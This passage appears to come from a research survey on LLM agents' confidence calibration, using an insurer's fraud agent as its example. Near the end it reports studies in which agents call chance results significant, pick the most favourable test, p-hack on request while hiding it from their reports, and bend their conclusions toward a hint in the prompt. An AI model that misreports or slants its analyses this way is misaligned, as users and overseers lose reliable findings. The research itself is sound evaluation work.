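A right answer now gets a reward of at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 0, so the agent never gains by failing on purpose. With both weights at 1, an answer given at 85% confidence gets about 1.98 if it is right and −0.72 if it is wrong. When the weights are equal, the stated confidence $q$ affects the reward only through the squared difference between confidence and outcome, so the agent still does best by stating its true chance of being right, as with the Brier score.

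On SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions outside the training data, this reward cut the 3B model's ECE from 0.61 to 0.19. Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.8% to 36.6%, and AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76, so the training did more than lower every confidence figure. On Natural Questions, the ECE was still 0.30. The experiments covered models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models, and the result may not carry over to those.

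### How multiplying confidences can end up measuring length

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had five models state their confidence at every step of simulated shopping (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld) and tasks on copies of real websites (REAL). He compared three prompts, two of which kept earlier confidence figures in the agent's view. GPT-5.1's confidence at the last step was too high with every prompt on every set of tasks, and its expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

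One way to get a single figure for the whole task is to multiply the agent's confidence in each step. If a task needs five steps, and each has a 90% chance of succeeding given that the earlier ones did, the whole task has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of success. Xiong and colleagues multiplied confidences across reasoning steps in 2023. On the household tasks, the product of GPT-5.1's confidences seemed to predict success very well, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96.

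Matsnev then replaced each confidence with a random number between 0 and 1 and multiplied these numbers together. In another test, he ignored confidence and scored each run as one divided by its number of steps. The table shows the range of AUROC across the three prompts.

| Score for the whole run | Shopping | Household tasks | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of GPT-5.1's confidences | 0.78–0.88 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.46–0.66 |
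| Product of random numbers | 0.71–0.81 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.40–0.54 |
| One divided by number of steps | 0.74–0.84 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.38–0.53 |

On the household tasks, the number of steps predicted success better than GPT-5.1's confidences did. A run's score is the product of its step confidences, so longer runs tend to score lower. A run of 8 steps at 85% confidence scores 0.27, while a run of 30 steps at 95% scores 0.21, although the agent was more confident at every step of the longer run. Failed household runs were systematically longer than successful ones, so any score that shrinks with length will appear to predict failure. On the shopping tasks, the real confidences improved prediction by only 0.02 to 0.05 over the step count.

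A geometric mean, the $T$-th root of a product of $T$ numbers, would remove most of this effect. Matsnev defines his score as a geometric mean, but his results fit only a plain product. Over a long run, the geometric mean of random numbers between 0 and 1 is about 0.37. With one prompt, though, the random scores had an ECE of 0.565 on household tasks where 57.5% of runs succeeded, so nearly all the scores were close to zero.

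Multiplying the estimates for each step can also mislead, because a task can succeed even when some of its steps go wrong. For example, an agent that opens the wrong cupboard can close it and try the next one.

### Where the estimates carry information

Agents' confidence at the last step often ranked successful runs above failed ones, and it does not automatically shrink as runs get longer. For GPT-5.1, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.90 on shopping tasks and 0.85 to 0.95 on household tasks, but only 0.42 to 0.73 on website tasks. By the last step, an agent can often see the outcome, such as a mug on the desk, so its confidence partly reflects what has already happened. The reviewers of software repairs could not see the test results, which may be why their estimates were barely better than chance. Run length may still affect confidence, because the shopping and website prompts include the current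 step number.

Agents can also estimate whether a request is clear enough, but their accuracy varies by type of task. Matsnev removed details from half of the household and shopping tasks and let the agent ask for clarification. On household tasks, 94% of the requests GPT-5.1 asked about were missing details, but it did not ask about roughly half of the incomplete requests. On shopping tasks, only 27% of the requests it asked about were missing details, which is worse than asking at random.

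In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7B Qwen agent to state, at each step, the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. On household tasks, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Much of this came from lowering the average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%, which was closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. The agent solved about 20% of the tasks, which implies that failed attempts were about four times as long as successful ones. In tests on recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output matched or beat the trained confidence in two of three environments.

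In the first three steps of a run, the step number barely predicts the outcome, yet training still raised the AUROC for those steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent became better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same household task. It did improve at this in the early steps of TextWorld, a set of text games. An insurer using such an agent could send the hard claims to a person at the start, but could not rely on the agent's confidence figure to choose between two attempts at the same claim.

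Newer models still give overconfident estimates, though these can be useful for ranking attempts by their chance of success. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of document-search agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence of 90 or more, while Claude Fable 5 varied its figures more. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model stated a probability for each before the main attempt. The researchers dropped 13 problems that already had solutions or were badly worded. The model's estimates for the other 87 averaged 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%). Its Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.351, whereas stating 50% every time would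 have scored 0.25.

The model's ranking of the problems was better, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine problems solved, however, the 95% interval for the AUROC is wide, from about 0.5 to 0.9 by a standard approximation. Some of the problems were also linked, so a single argument could solve two or three of them.

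The model's overconfidence probably looks worse than it is because the model chose problems to which it had given high estimates. Such a list will include many problems whose chances the model overestimated and leave out many whose chances it underestimated. Its average error across all open problems in the field could therefore be smaller. The same effect would appear if an insurer checked only the claims that its agent had flagged with high confidence.

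## What does a stated confidence report about the model, and does the model act on it?

When a model states a confidence, it draws on a judgement it formed while processing its own answer. But the figure can misrepresent that judgement, and models often act against the figures they give. Both problems are separate from whether the figures match how often the model is right. An agent that is overconfident in its fraud flags might still be reporting something real about its internal state, and an agent with well-calibrated figures might ignore them when it decides whether to block a payment.

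### Where the number comes from

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers called *activations*. A mechanism called attention lets later tokens use the activations of earlier ones, but not the reverse, so researchers can test when a model forms its confidence.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, trivia questions and its own earlier answers. Each answer was followed by a line break, a request to rate confidence, and a colon, after which the model wrote its rating. If the model works out its confidence only on request, the activations at the line break should contain no confidence judgement, because the request comes later. If it forms a judgement while answering, changing those activations should change the rating.

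The researchers first used *steering*. They found the direction in which activations differ between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and pushed the activations along it. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of about 60. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

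In a patching experiment, Kumaran and colleagues next replaced the answer's activations with averages from other questions, and the confidence ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the confidence.

To test whether the line break only held the content of the answer, they also swapped its activations between questions. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence question. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had smaller effects.

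Finally, they blocked attention between chosen tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked link | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the final colon to the question and answer | about 10%, same as control | none |
| From the final colon to the line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| From the line break to the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

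The order of the layers suggests that the model gathers a judgement from the answer, stores it at the line break and reads it out at the colon. But blocking the link between the line break and the colon left about four in five ratings unchanged, so the judgement must also reach the colon by other routes. Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored judgement as the dominant route, not the only one. With their original, longer prompt, blocking this link had no effect, perhaps because the information passed through the hundred or more tokens in between.

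The stored judgement contains information beyond the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Despite this extra information, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly less well than the average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

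These experiments mostly used short answers without a reasoning trace. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swapping again pointed to the line break, but disrupting the line break alone had little effect, apparently because the reasoning trace held the same information. An agent's long transcript probably gives the model even more places to get this information.

### What pushes the number up

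Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence. Two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answered questions and then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have given the correct one. In some cases confidence then fell sharply, and the researchers traced which components caused the difference.

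The researchers measured the model's preference for high figures as the average score it gave to numbers between 70 and 99, minus the average for numbers between 0 and 30. Cutting fewer than 0.6% of the links between components removed 74% to 79% of this preference. Weakening the ten most important components reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on a set of factual questions from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. An insurer would not need this method to correct the model's average confidence, since Platt scaling reduced Llama's ECE to 0.008 without changing the model's internals. The experiment is more useful as evidence that these components cause much of the overconfidence.

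The model's preference for high confidence figures was stronger for its own answer than for any substitute, and the components did not respond to whether the answer was true. In one example, the Qwen model had answered that Henry Feilden was an architect, when he was a politician. Across such cases, replacing the wrong answer with the correct one lowered the preference for high figures by 8.5. Replacing it with another plausible wrong answer, such as "priest", lowered it by 7.7, and with an unrelated phrase, such as "board game", by 8.7.

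However, Zhao and colleagues based this result on cases in which the correct answer lowered the model's confidence. When they separately traced cases in which it raised confidence, where the model seemed to recognise the truth, none of the ten most important components were the same. Their result therefore describes one kind of overconfident error, and other components may respond to the truth.

The two studies are compatible on how the figure arises. A model could store a judgement that separates better answers from worse ones, and later components could then push most figures upwards. Its confidence would rank answers fairly well but be too high, as agents' estimates sometimes are. Both groups tested a 7B Qwen 2.5 model and each found the mechanism it describes there, so model size alone does not explain the difference between their findings.

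The two groups disagree more on what the figure means. Kumaran and colleagues interpret it as the model's evaluation of how well its answer fits the question. Zhao and colleagues argue that the components that produce high figures are largely separate from those that retrieve facts. In the 3B Qwen model, the two sets shared only three of their ten most important components. Neither group traced both mechanisms on the same questions, which would show how much of a given figure comes from the model's evaluation of its answer and how much from the mechanism that raises it.

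### What a probe can read from an agent

A model's activations can contain information about whether it succeeded, even if that information is never stated in its output. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, recorded the activations of three open coding models as they worked on command-line, database and Python tasks for up to ten turns. They then trained a *probe*, a simple statistical model, to predict success from the activations at the end of each action. On tasks outside its training data, the probe separated successful runs from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for token probabilities. A stronger method, which used patterns in the output across the whole run, did worse than the probe in eight of nine comparisons.

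Mammen and colleagues did not ask the agents for their confidence, so the experiment cannot show that the probe outperforms a stated figure. They also trained the probe on runs with known outcomes, and it may have picked up signs of an easy task that the agent never uses. Kumaran and colleagues found that probes could read confidence even at tokens where steering had no effect. An insurer with access to an open model's activations could still use a probe to compute an additional confidence figure, if it had enough investigated claims to train the probe.

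### Does the figure match the model's own consistency?

*Faithful calibration* compares the confidence a model expresses with how consistently it gives the same answer, not with the truth. Despite its name, it does not concern whether the model's reasons produced its decision. Yona and colleagues measure a model's internal confidence in an answer $A$, written $\text{conf}(A)$, by a form of sampling agreement, the share of further answers that do not contradict it. They then compare this with $d$, the probability that a reader would give the answer based on the model's wording alone. For a response with $n$ claims, the score is

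$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|d_i - \text{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

Suppose the fraud agent states 85% confidence that a claim is fraudulent, but only 12 of 20 further runs agree. Its internal confidence is 0.60, which is 0.25 below the stated figure, so its score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If 85% of such claims turn out to be fraudulent, the stated figure is well calibrated, even though it overstates the model's consistency. An agent that states 100% and gives the same wrong verdict in every run gets a perfect score.

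A model that rarely changes its answer could score well just by always sounding certain. To prevent this, the usual metric, cMFG, averages scores evenly across levels of internal confidence. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7, and that a model scores 0.5 when its expressed confidence is unrelated to its internal confidence.

That baseline fits a model that always sounds completely certain, but other uninformative models can score higher. If internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that always states the same $d$ scores

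$$1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

A model that always states 100% confidence would score 0.50, one that always states 85% would score 0.63, and one that always states 50% would score 0.75. A typical score of 0.6 therefore doesn't prove that the stated confidence tracks the model's consistency at all.

A correlation tests this more directly because it shows whether expressed confidence rises with internal confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence expressed in the wording of reasoning traces with three measures of internal confidence. Across traces, the rank correlation between expressed confidence and the consistency of repeated samples was only 0.10, but it was 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities. Whether a model's wording counts as faithful therefore depends heavily on how its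 internal confidence is measured. The paper's overall scores were mostly between 0.64 and 0.78, but they use a modified metric that is not directly comparable with the usual one.

A model's wording can also become more cautious without a matching drop in its internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version trained on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level questions, the trained version's wording was less decisive (0.46, compared with 0.80 for the original), but a measure of internal confidence based on its activations was higher (0.89, compared with 0.84). A claims handler who reads "wait, let me check that again" in such a trace would be wrong to assume the model has become less certain.

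An insurer that learned what a model means by "probably" in car theft claims could not safely apply that meaning to house fires. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, it calculated the model's average consistency on one part of a question set and used that average to predict consistency on other questions. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same set, but 0.26 on other sets.

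Perfect faithful calibration would not always be desirable. In Wagner and Abend's example, a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and a model predicts that side on every run. The faithfulness formula gives the model 0.6 if it honestly states 60% confidence, but the maximum score if it states 100%, because its predictions are fully consistent.

### Whether models follow their own figures

An agent that acts on its confidence should answer less readily when the penalty for a mistake is larger. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and deducted $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. By the rule that set the insurer's threshold, a model should answer only when its confidence is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.8 for a penalty of 4, 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for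 a penalty of 100.

The models kept answering nearly every question as the penalty rose to 100, and their stated confidence barely changed. Their confidence should not change, because the penalty does not affect how likely an answer is to be right. The table shows results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are divided by $1+\lambda$ so that large penalties do not dominate.

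| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Actual score | Score if software applied the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 0.94 | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

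The last column shows how each model would have scored if a program had withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. All ten would have scored higher, but still below the 0 that a model would get by declining every question. The gain on this test therefore came from answering less often, and it does not show that the stated confidences distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They were more useful on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that were easier for the models. The same rule raised GPT-5-mini's score there from 0.25 to 0.32, averaged over all penalties.

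The main prompt asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged it to answer. Wang and colleagues therefore also told the models to use their confidence when deciding and to decline if they were not confident enough. This made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models' decisions might fit some internal probability better than they fit the stated one.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found similar gaps in seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the models for the probability of future events and separately told them to bet up to $100 at a prediction market's odds. A model that gives an event 70% when the market gives it 50% should bet that it will happen. For every model, at most 79% of bets were on the side its own estimate favoured, and the GPT models bet against their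 own estimates more often than not.

In a trial with a fair coin, all but one of the models bet on the right side every time, so most of them could do the arithmetic. The bets weren't random either, because the models mostly chose the same side when Pal and colleagues changed how much risk the models should accept. The models saw the market's odds only when betting, and a sensible bettor might move its estimate towards those odds. But a bettor whose estimate moves from 70% towards 50% has a reason to bet less on the same side, not to switch sides.

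In a second test, the models could search for a reliable answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. They generally searched more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and for Mistral Small it was close to zero when measured with stated confidence. In a third test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. The models were somewhat more likely to keep answers in which they had more confidence, as measured by token probabilities or repeated samples. GPT-4o did this most consistently, while the Gemini models did no better than much smaller open models.

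Better-calibrated models did not reliably behave more consistently. Across the experiments, the average correlation between calibration and consistency was 0.17, but this estimate is very rough because each comparison included at most seven models. An insurer that has checked an agent's calibration on past claims therefore still has to check whether the agent escalates the claims it rates as doubtful.

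### Evidence that confidence does guide decisions

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the options and also asked the models to state their confidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to decline. Confidence from the first round predicted which questions the models would decline, with an effect about ten times as large as those of the alternative explanations tested. Stated confidence improved the prediction in all four models, although it was worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

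Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma's activations to test whether confidence affects how often it declines to answer. Gemma declined less often when they steered it towards high confidence and more often when they steered it towards low confidence. However, they found the steering direction by comparing questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer over declining with questions on which that preference was slight, so the direction may partly represent a preference for answering. Their further analysis attributed most of the effect to a shift in confidence between declining and the real answers, but that shift is hard to distinguish from such a preference.

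The two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to, because the studies tested different things. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model declines the questions about which it is least confident. Wang and colleagues tested whether it declines more questions when the penalty for errors rises. A model that always declines below an internal confidence of 30% would pass the first test and fail the second. The studies also gave different instructions. Kumaran and colleagues warned the models that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In a later experiment, they gave the models an explicit confidence threshold, and the models used their confidence to apply it. Wang and colleagues gave only the penalty, so the models had to work out the threshold themselves.

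### How a signal can guide the action but not the figure

The stated figure and the action can both depend on the same internal signal without the action depending on the figure. Suppose the fraud agent blocks a payment when its internal signal is above 0.55 and otherwise sends the claim to a person. One claim has a signal of 0.50 and another has 0.60. The components that inflate confidence push both figures up, and the agent rounds both to 85%. It sends the first claim to a person and blocks the second. The signal determined both actions, but the agent seems to the handler to ignore its own confidence, because the handler sees 85% for both claims.

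Kumaran and colleagues found support for this view in Gemma's activations, which contained more information about confidence than either the option probabilities or the stated figure. But Pal and colleagues suggest that models may have no fixed internal confidence and may assess the same question differently when they rate it, bet on it or defend it. If so, no improvement in how models state their confidence would make the figure predict every action.

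Once an agent has written down a confidence figure, the figure can also affect its later behaviour, because the model reads it at later steps. When Pal and colleagues asked three open models to add a confidence figure to their first answer, the models' later reactions to a challenge fitted their sampling agreement better, by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. The fit with token probabilities hardly changed. Instead of relying on this effect for decisions with a known cost, such as blocking a payment, the insurer can correct the figure against investigated claims and then have ordinary software compare it with the threshold.

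## Does running a statistical analysis make an agent's confidence reliable?

Running a statistical analysis does not make an agent's conclusion or confidence reliable, although it does produce figures that others can check. The agent still chooses which tests to run, decides when to stop and interprets the results. In experiments, agents often reported patterns in data that contained none, and some changed their conclusions when the user hinted at a preferred answer.

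Suppose the insurer asks its agent whether claims on new policies are fraudulent more often than claims on old ones. The agent writes code to fit a statistical model to the 2,000 past claims and answers yes. To judge that answer, it helps to know how often the agent would have said yes if policy age made no difference.

### Rerunning the agent on shuffled data

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, turned this idea into a test. They gave a coding agent a dataset and a yes-or-no question, and asked for an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They ran the agent many times on the real data and many times on a copy with each column shuffled separately. The shuffled insurance records would contain as many new policies and frauds as before, but the two would no longer be related, so a sound analysis should nearly always produce a no.

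In every run, the researchers also made one change that should not affect the conclusion. They added irrelevant columns, gave the columns generic names, swapped the column names, or told the agent beforehand to expect a yes or a no. Swapping the names is more likely to mislead the agent than the other changes, because the agent has to notice that the labels are wrong. But on every dataset, the type of change explained less than 6% of the variation in answers, and most of the variation was between runs with the same type of change.

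The researchers then applied two checks. The *Yes check* tests whether the average answer on the real data is above 50 by more than run-to-run variation would explain. It draws thousands of new sets of answers at random from the observed ones, with repeats allowed, and counts how often their average is 50 or lower. The *Overlap check* measures how similar the answers on real data are to those on shuffled data. If $f_{\text{real}}$ and $f_{\text{shuffled}}$ are the two distributions of answers, the overlap is

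$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\bigl(f_{\text{real}}(x),\, f_{\text{shuffled}}(x)\bigr)\,dx$$

It is 0 if the distributions have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Rewolinski and colleagues set the limit at 0.2.

Suppose the insurer runs its agent ten times on the real claims and gets 30, 45, 50, 60, 65, 70, 70, 75, 75 and 80. The average is 62, and only about 1% of the redrawn averages are 50 or lower, so the agent passes the Yes check. On shuffled claims it answers 10, 15, 20, 25, 25, 30, 35, 40, 55 and 65, an average of 32. Sorting both sets of answers into ranges gives a rough estimate of the overlap.

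| Answer | Runs on real claims | Runs on shuffled claims | Smaller of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 21–40 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 41–60 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 61–80 | 6 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 81–100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap | | | 0.3 |

With an overlap of 0.3, the agent fails the Overlap check. It usually leans towards yes on the real claims, but its answers are not distinct enough from those it gives when there is nothing to find. (The researchers fitted smooth curves to the answers instead of using ranges.)

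### Results on eleven datasets

Rewolinski and colleagues ran GPT-5.2-Codex 100 times on real data and 100 times on shuffled data for each of eleven published datasets.

| Question | Average answer, real data | Average answer, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get better ratings? | 70 | 7 | 0.00 | both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 94 | 27 | 0.02 | both |
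| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 64 | 23 | 0.05 | both |
| Do age, sex and help affect chimpanzees' nut-cracking? | 70 | 30 | 0.07 | both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53 | 30 | 0.10 | both |
| Do pupils do better with fewer students per teacher? | 56 | 17 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect monkeys' contests? | 30 | 25 | 0.54 | neither |
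| Do people take hurricanes with feminine names less seriously? | 28 | 21 | 0.55 | neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic readers? | 21 | 25 | 0.68 | neither |
| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 21 | 30 | 0.75 | neither |
| Does children's reliance on others vary with age and culture? | 34 | 32 | 0.84 | neither |

Five datasets passed both checks, but at least one run answered yes on each of the eleven. A user who ran the agent once could therefore have received a polished analysis supporting any of these claims. Failing both checks is not itself an error, since the agent's average answer on those five datasets was no.

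For eight datasets, five to ten runs reproduced the full result at least 95% of the time. The question about students per teacher needed about 50 runs to reproduce it even half the time, and the mortgage result took about 100 runs to settle. The mortgage average was only 3.5 points above the midpoint, and it passed the Yes check with a p-value of 0.02. With 25 runs and the same average and spread, the p-value would have been about 0.15. Like sampling agreement, this p-value measures the agent's consistency, not the strength of the evidence.

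The checks respond to real patterns. When the researchers replaced the outcomes with artificial ones unrelated to the other columns, every dataset failed both checks. As they strengthened the relation, the agent's answers generally rose and the overlap fell. In a stricter comparison, they used artificial data with a weak pattern that explained 1% of the variation. The red-card and mortgage datasets no longer passed, because the agent answered yes on average even to the weak pattern. With enough records, a tiny difference can be statistically significant, but an insurer deciding whether to investigate every new policy would want to know that the difference is large enough to matter.

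An agent can pass both checks and still be wrong. Suppose the insurer sells most new policies online, and online customers commit more fraud whatever the age of their policy. An agent that ignores the sales channel could blame new policies for the fraud in all 100 runs. Shuffling would remove that false link as well as any true one, so the answers would look grounded in the data. The model may also have seen the published datasets in training, which could make its answers more stable than they would be on an insurer's private records.

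### Misread p-values and favourable tests

Most of the yes answers on shuffled data came from two errors. One was misreading statistical significance. In one run on the affairs data, the agent found that 25.7% of people without children had had an affair, against 24.7% of people with children. The p-value was 0.78, so a gap at least that large would be common if having children were unrelated to having affairs. A second test gave a p-value of 0.87. The agent still wrote that the data supported the claim and answered 80.

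The other error was to run several tests and rely on the most favourable one. In a run on the nut-cracking data, the agent found no significant effect of age or help. Sex had a p-value of 0.012 in one model, but no effect was significant in another. The agent answered 60, calling this a weak yes. If there is no real effect and an agent runs ten independent tests, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

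McShane, Gal and Duhachek found that older versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also treated the conventional p-value thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10 as sharp cutoffs. An agent that does this may treat p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 as opposite findings, although the evidence is almost the same.

Trying many analyses can mislead an agent even when it reads each result correctly. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) tested eleven models on 240 simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Each model tried analyses over ten rounds and saw the estimate and p-value every time. A valid 5% test should report an effect in 5% of such experiments, but the models' final analyses did so in 9.6% to 12.5%. Ten independent tests would give at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The models' rates were well below that, presumably because ten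 analyses of the same data give similar results.

When each model had to choose its analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%. It rose again, to between 8.8% and 12.1%, when the researchers reran those analyses on the complete data and reported the most significant one. Much of the problem therefore came from the order in which the agent saw the data and chose the analysis.

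### How much evidence an agent requires

An agent that reports a pattern usually does not state how much evidence it required. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured this threshold with simulated investment returns. Each agent received 700 months of returns and eight series that might help predict them. It had to build a forecasting model and say whether it would predict returns better than the average of past returns. In 110 samples, none of the eight series had any relation to the returns.

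Four agents reported that they could beat the average in 16% to 44% of these samples. A standard test, corrected for the number of series it examined, found a pattern in 8%. Liu then added a sentence to the instructions for three of the agents, telling them to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no pattern at the 5% level after accounting for every model they had tried. The table compares results with and without that sentence. The weak pattern explains 1% of the variation in returns.

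| | No pattern | Weak pattern | No pattern, 5% rule | Weak pattern, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 3% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 59% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 71% | 1% | 15% |
| Standard test | 8% | 56% | | |

(The GPT rows come from a second round of runs. In the first, Sol reported a pattern in 16% of the samples without one, and Terra in 44%.)

Without the rule, the three agents found the weak pattern more often than the standard test did, but mostly because they accepted weaker evidence. When Liu loosened the test until it gave as many false alarms as each agent, none of the three clearly outperformed it. The fourth agent, the open model Qwen3-32B, did clearly worse.

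The rule nearly eliminated false alarms, but it made the two GPT agents miss most of the real patterns. A standard test with a 1% false alarm rate would have found about 25% of the weak patterns, while Sol found 6% and Terra found 15%. An insurer could add the same sentence and get fewer false findings about new policies, but it would not know how many true ones the agent had stopped reporting. Liu suggests letting the agent develop the forecast, then running a test, fixed in advance, on data the agent has not seen.

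### Whether an agent can tell how shaky its analysis is

The insurer would not need 100 runs if an agent could recognise an unstable analysis. Rewolinski and colleagues tested whether a supervising agent, also GPT-5.2-Codex, could do this by reading one finished analysis and its code, without running anything. The agent estimated how many of 100 reruns, with slightly different but reasonable choices, would give a more positive answer, and the researchers compared its estimate with the share of actual runs that did.

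The correlation was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data, and most estimates fell between 30 and 70. The supervisor was less informative on the shuffled data, where a false finding was the main risk. However, its estimates did not measure the analyst's confidence in its own conclusion, and its task was unusually hard. It had to judge whether one run was higher or lower than other runs on the same dataset, so knowing that the evidence was strong overall would not have helped. The result is good evidence against using such an estimate in place of reruns, but it does not show that agents cannot tell a strong finding from a weak one.

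Liu's experiment comes closer to measuring confidence in the ordinary sense, because each agent gave a probability that its own model would beat the average over the next 360 months. When the agents predicted success, these probabilities were too high.

| | Average stated probability | Share that beat the average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 66% | 35% |
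| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 8% |

The size of these gaps depends partly on the study's design. Nearly a third of the samples contained no pattern, and the agents would have been right more often if more samples had contained one. Liu also counted runs without a usable forecast as failures, which may account for some of Qwen's gap. The probabilities added almost nothing to the agents' verdicts, and correcting for average overconfidence would not fix that. Knowing the exact probability, and not just whether the agent had predicted success, improved the Brier score by at most 0.005.

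### When the user wants a particular answer

*P-hacking* means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, then reporting that one. Agents make this easy, since a user can order a hundred analyses in an afternoon. Rewolinski and colleagues cite *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a 2026 study by Asher and colleagues, as evidence that agents need guardrails to stop people from using them to p-hack.

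Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested how much instructions can change the results. Four models analysed three datasets in 4,946 runs. The instructions ranged from taking a sceptical view of the hypothesis to finding the strongest possible support for it without mentioning this in the report. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these extremes by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

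A separate agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, audited the full transcripts and rejected a third of all runs, including 23% of those with neutral instructions and 57% of those with the strongest. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences in support but did not remove them, so some slanted analyses passed an auditor that could see every step. Because the strongest instructions openly demanded p-hacking, the experiment measures how well agents do it on request, not how often they do it on their own.

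Telling the agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect, but Liu found a much larger effect from adding a single sentence. When the sentence claimed that earlier research pointed to a real pattern, Opus predicted success in 61% of samples, compared with 32% when the sentence said that success was very unlikely. For Terra, the shares were 87% and 34%. Some of Terra's models exploited a flaw in these samples, but the difference was still 42 points after a worst-case correction.

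The difference between the two studies may come from what the agents had to report. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate and required a confidence interval and a p-value, while Liu let each agent decide how much evidence was enough. Liu's sentence also described earlier research, which a reasonable analyst might take into account when the data are weak. The insurer would still be wrong to count the agent's verdict as independent support for a belief that the insurer had put in the prompt.

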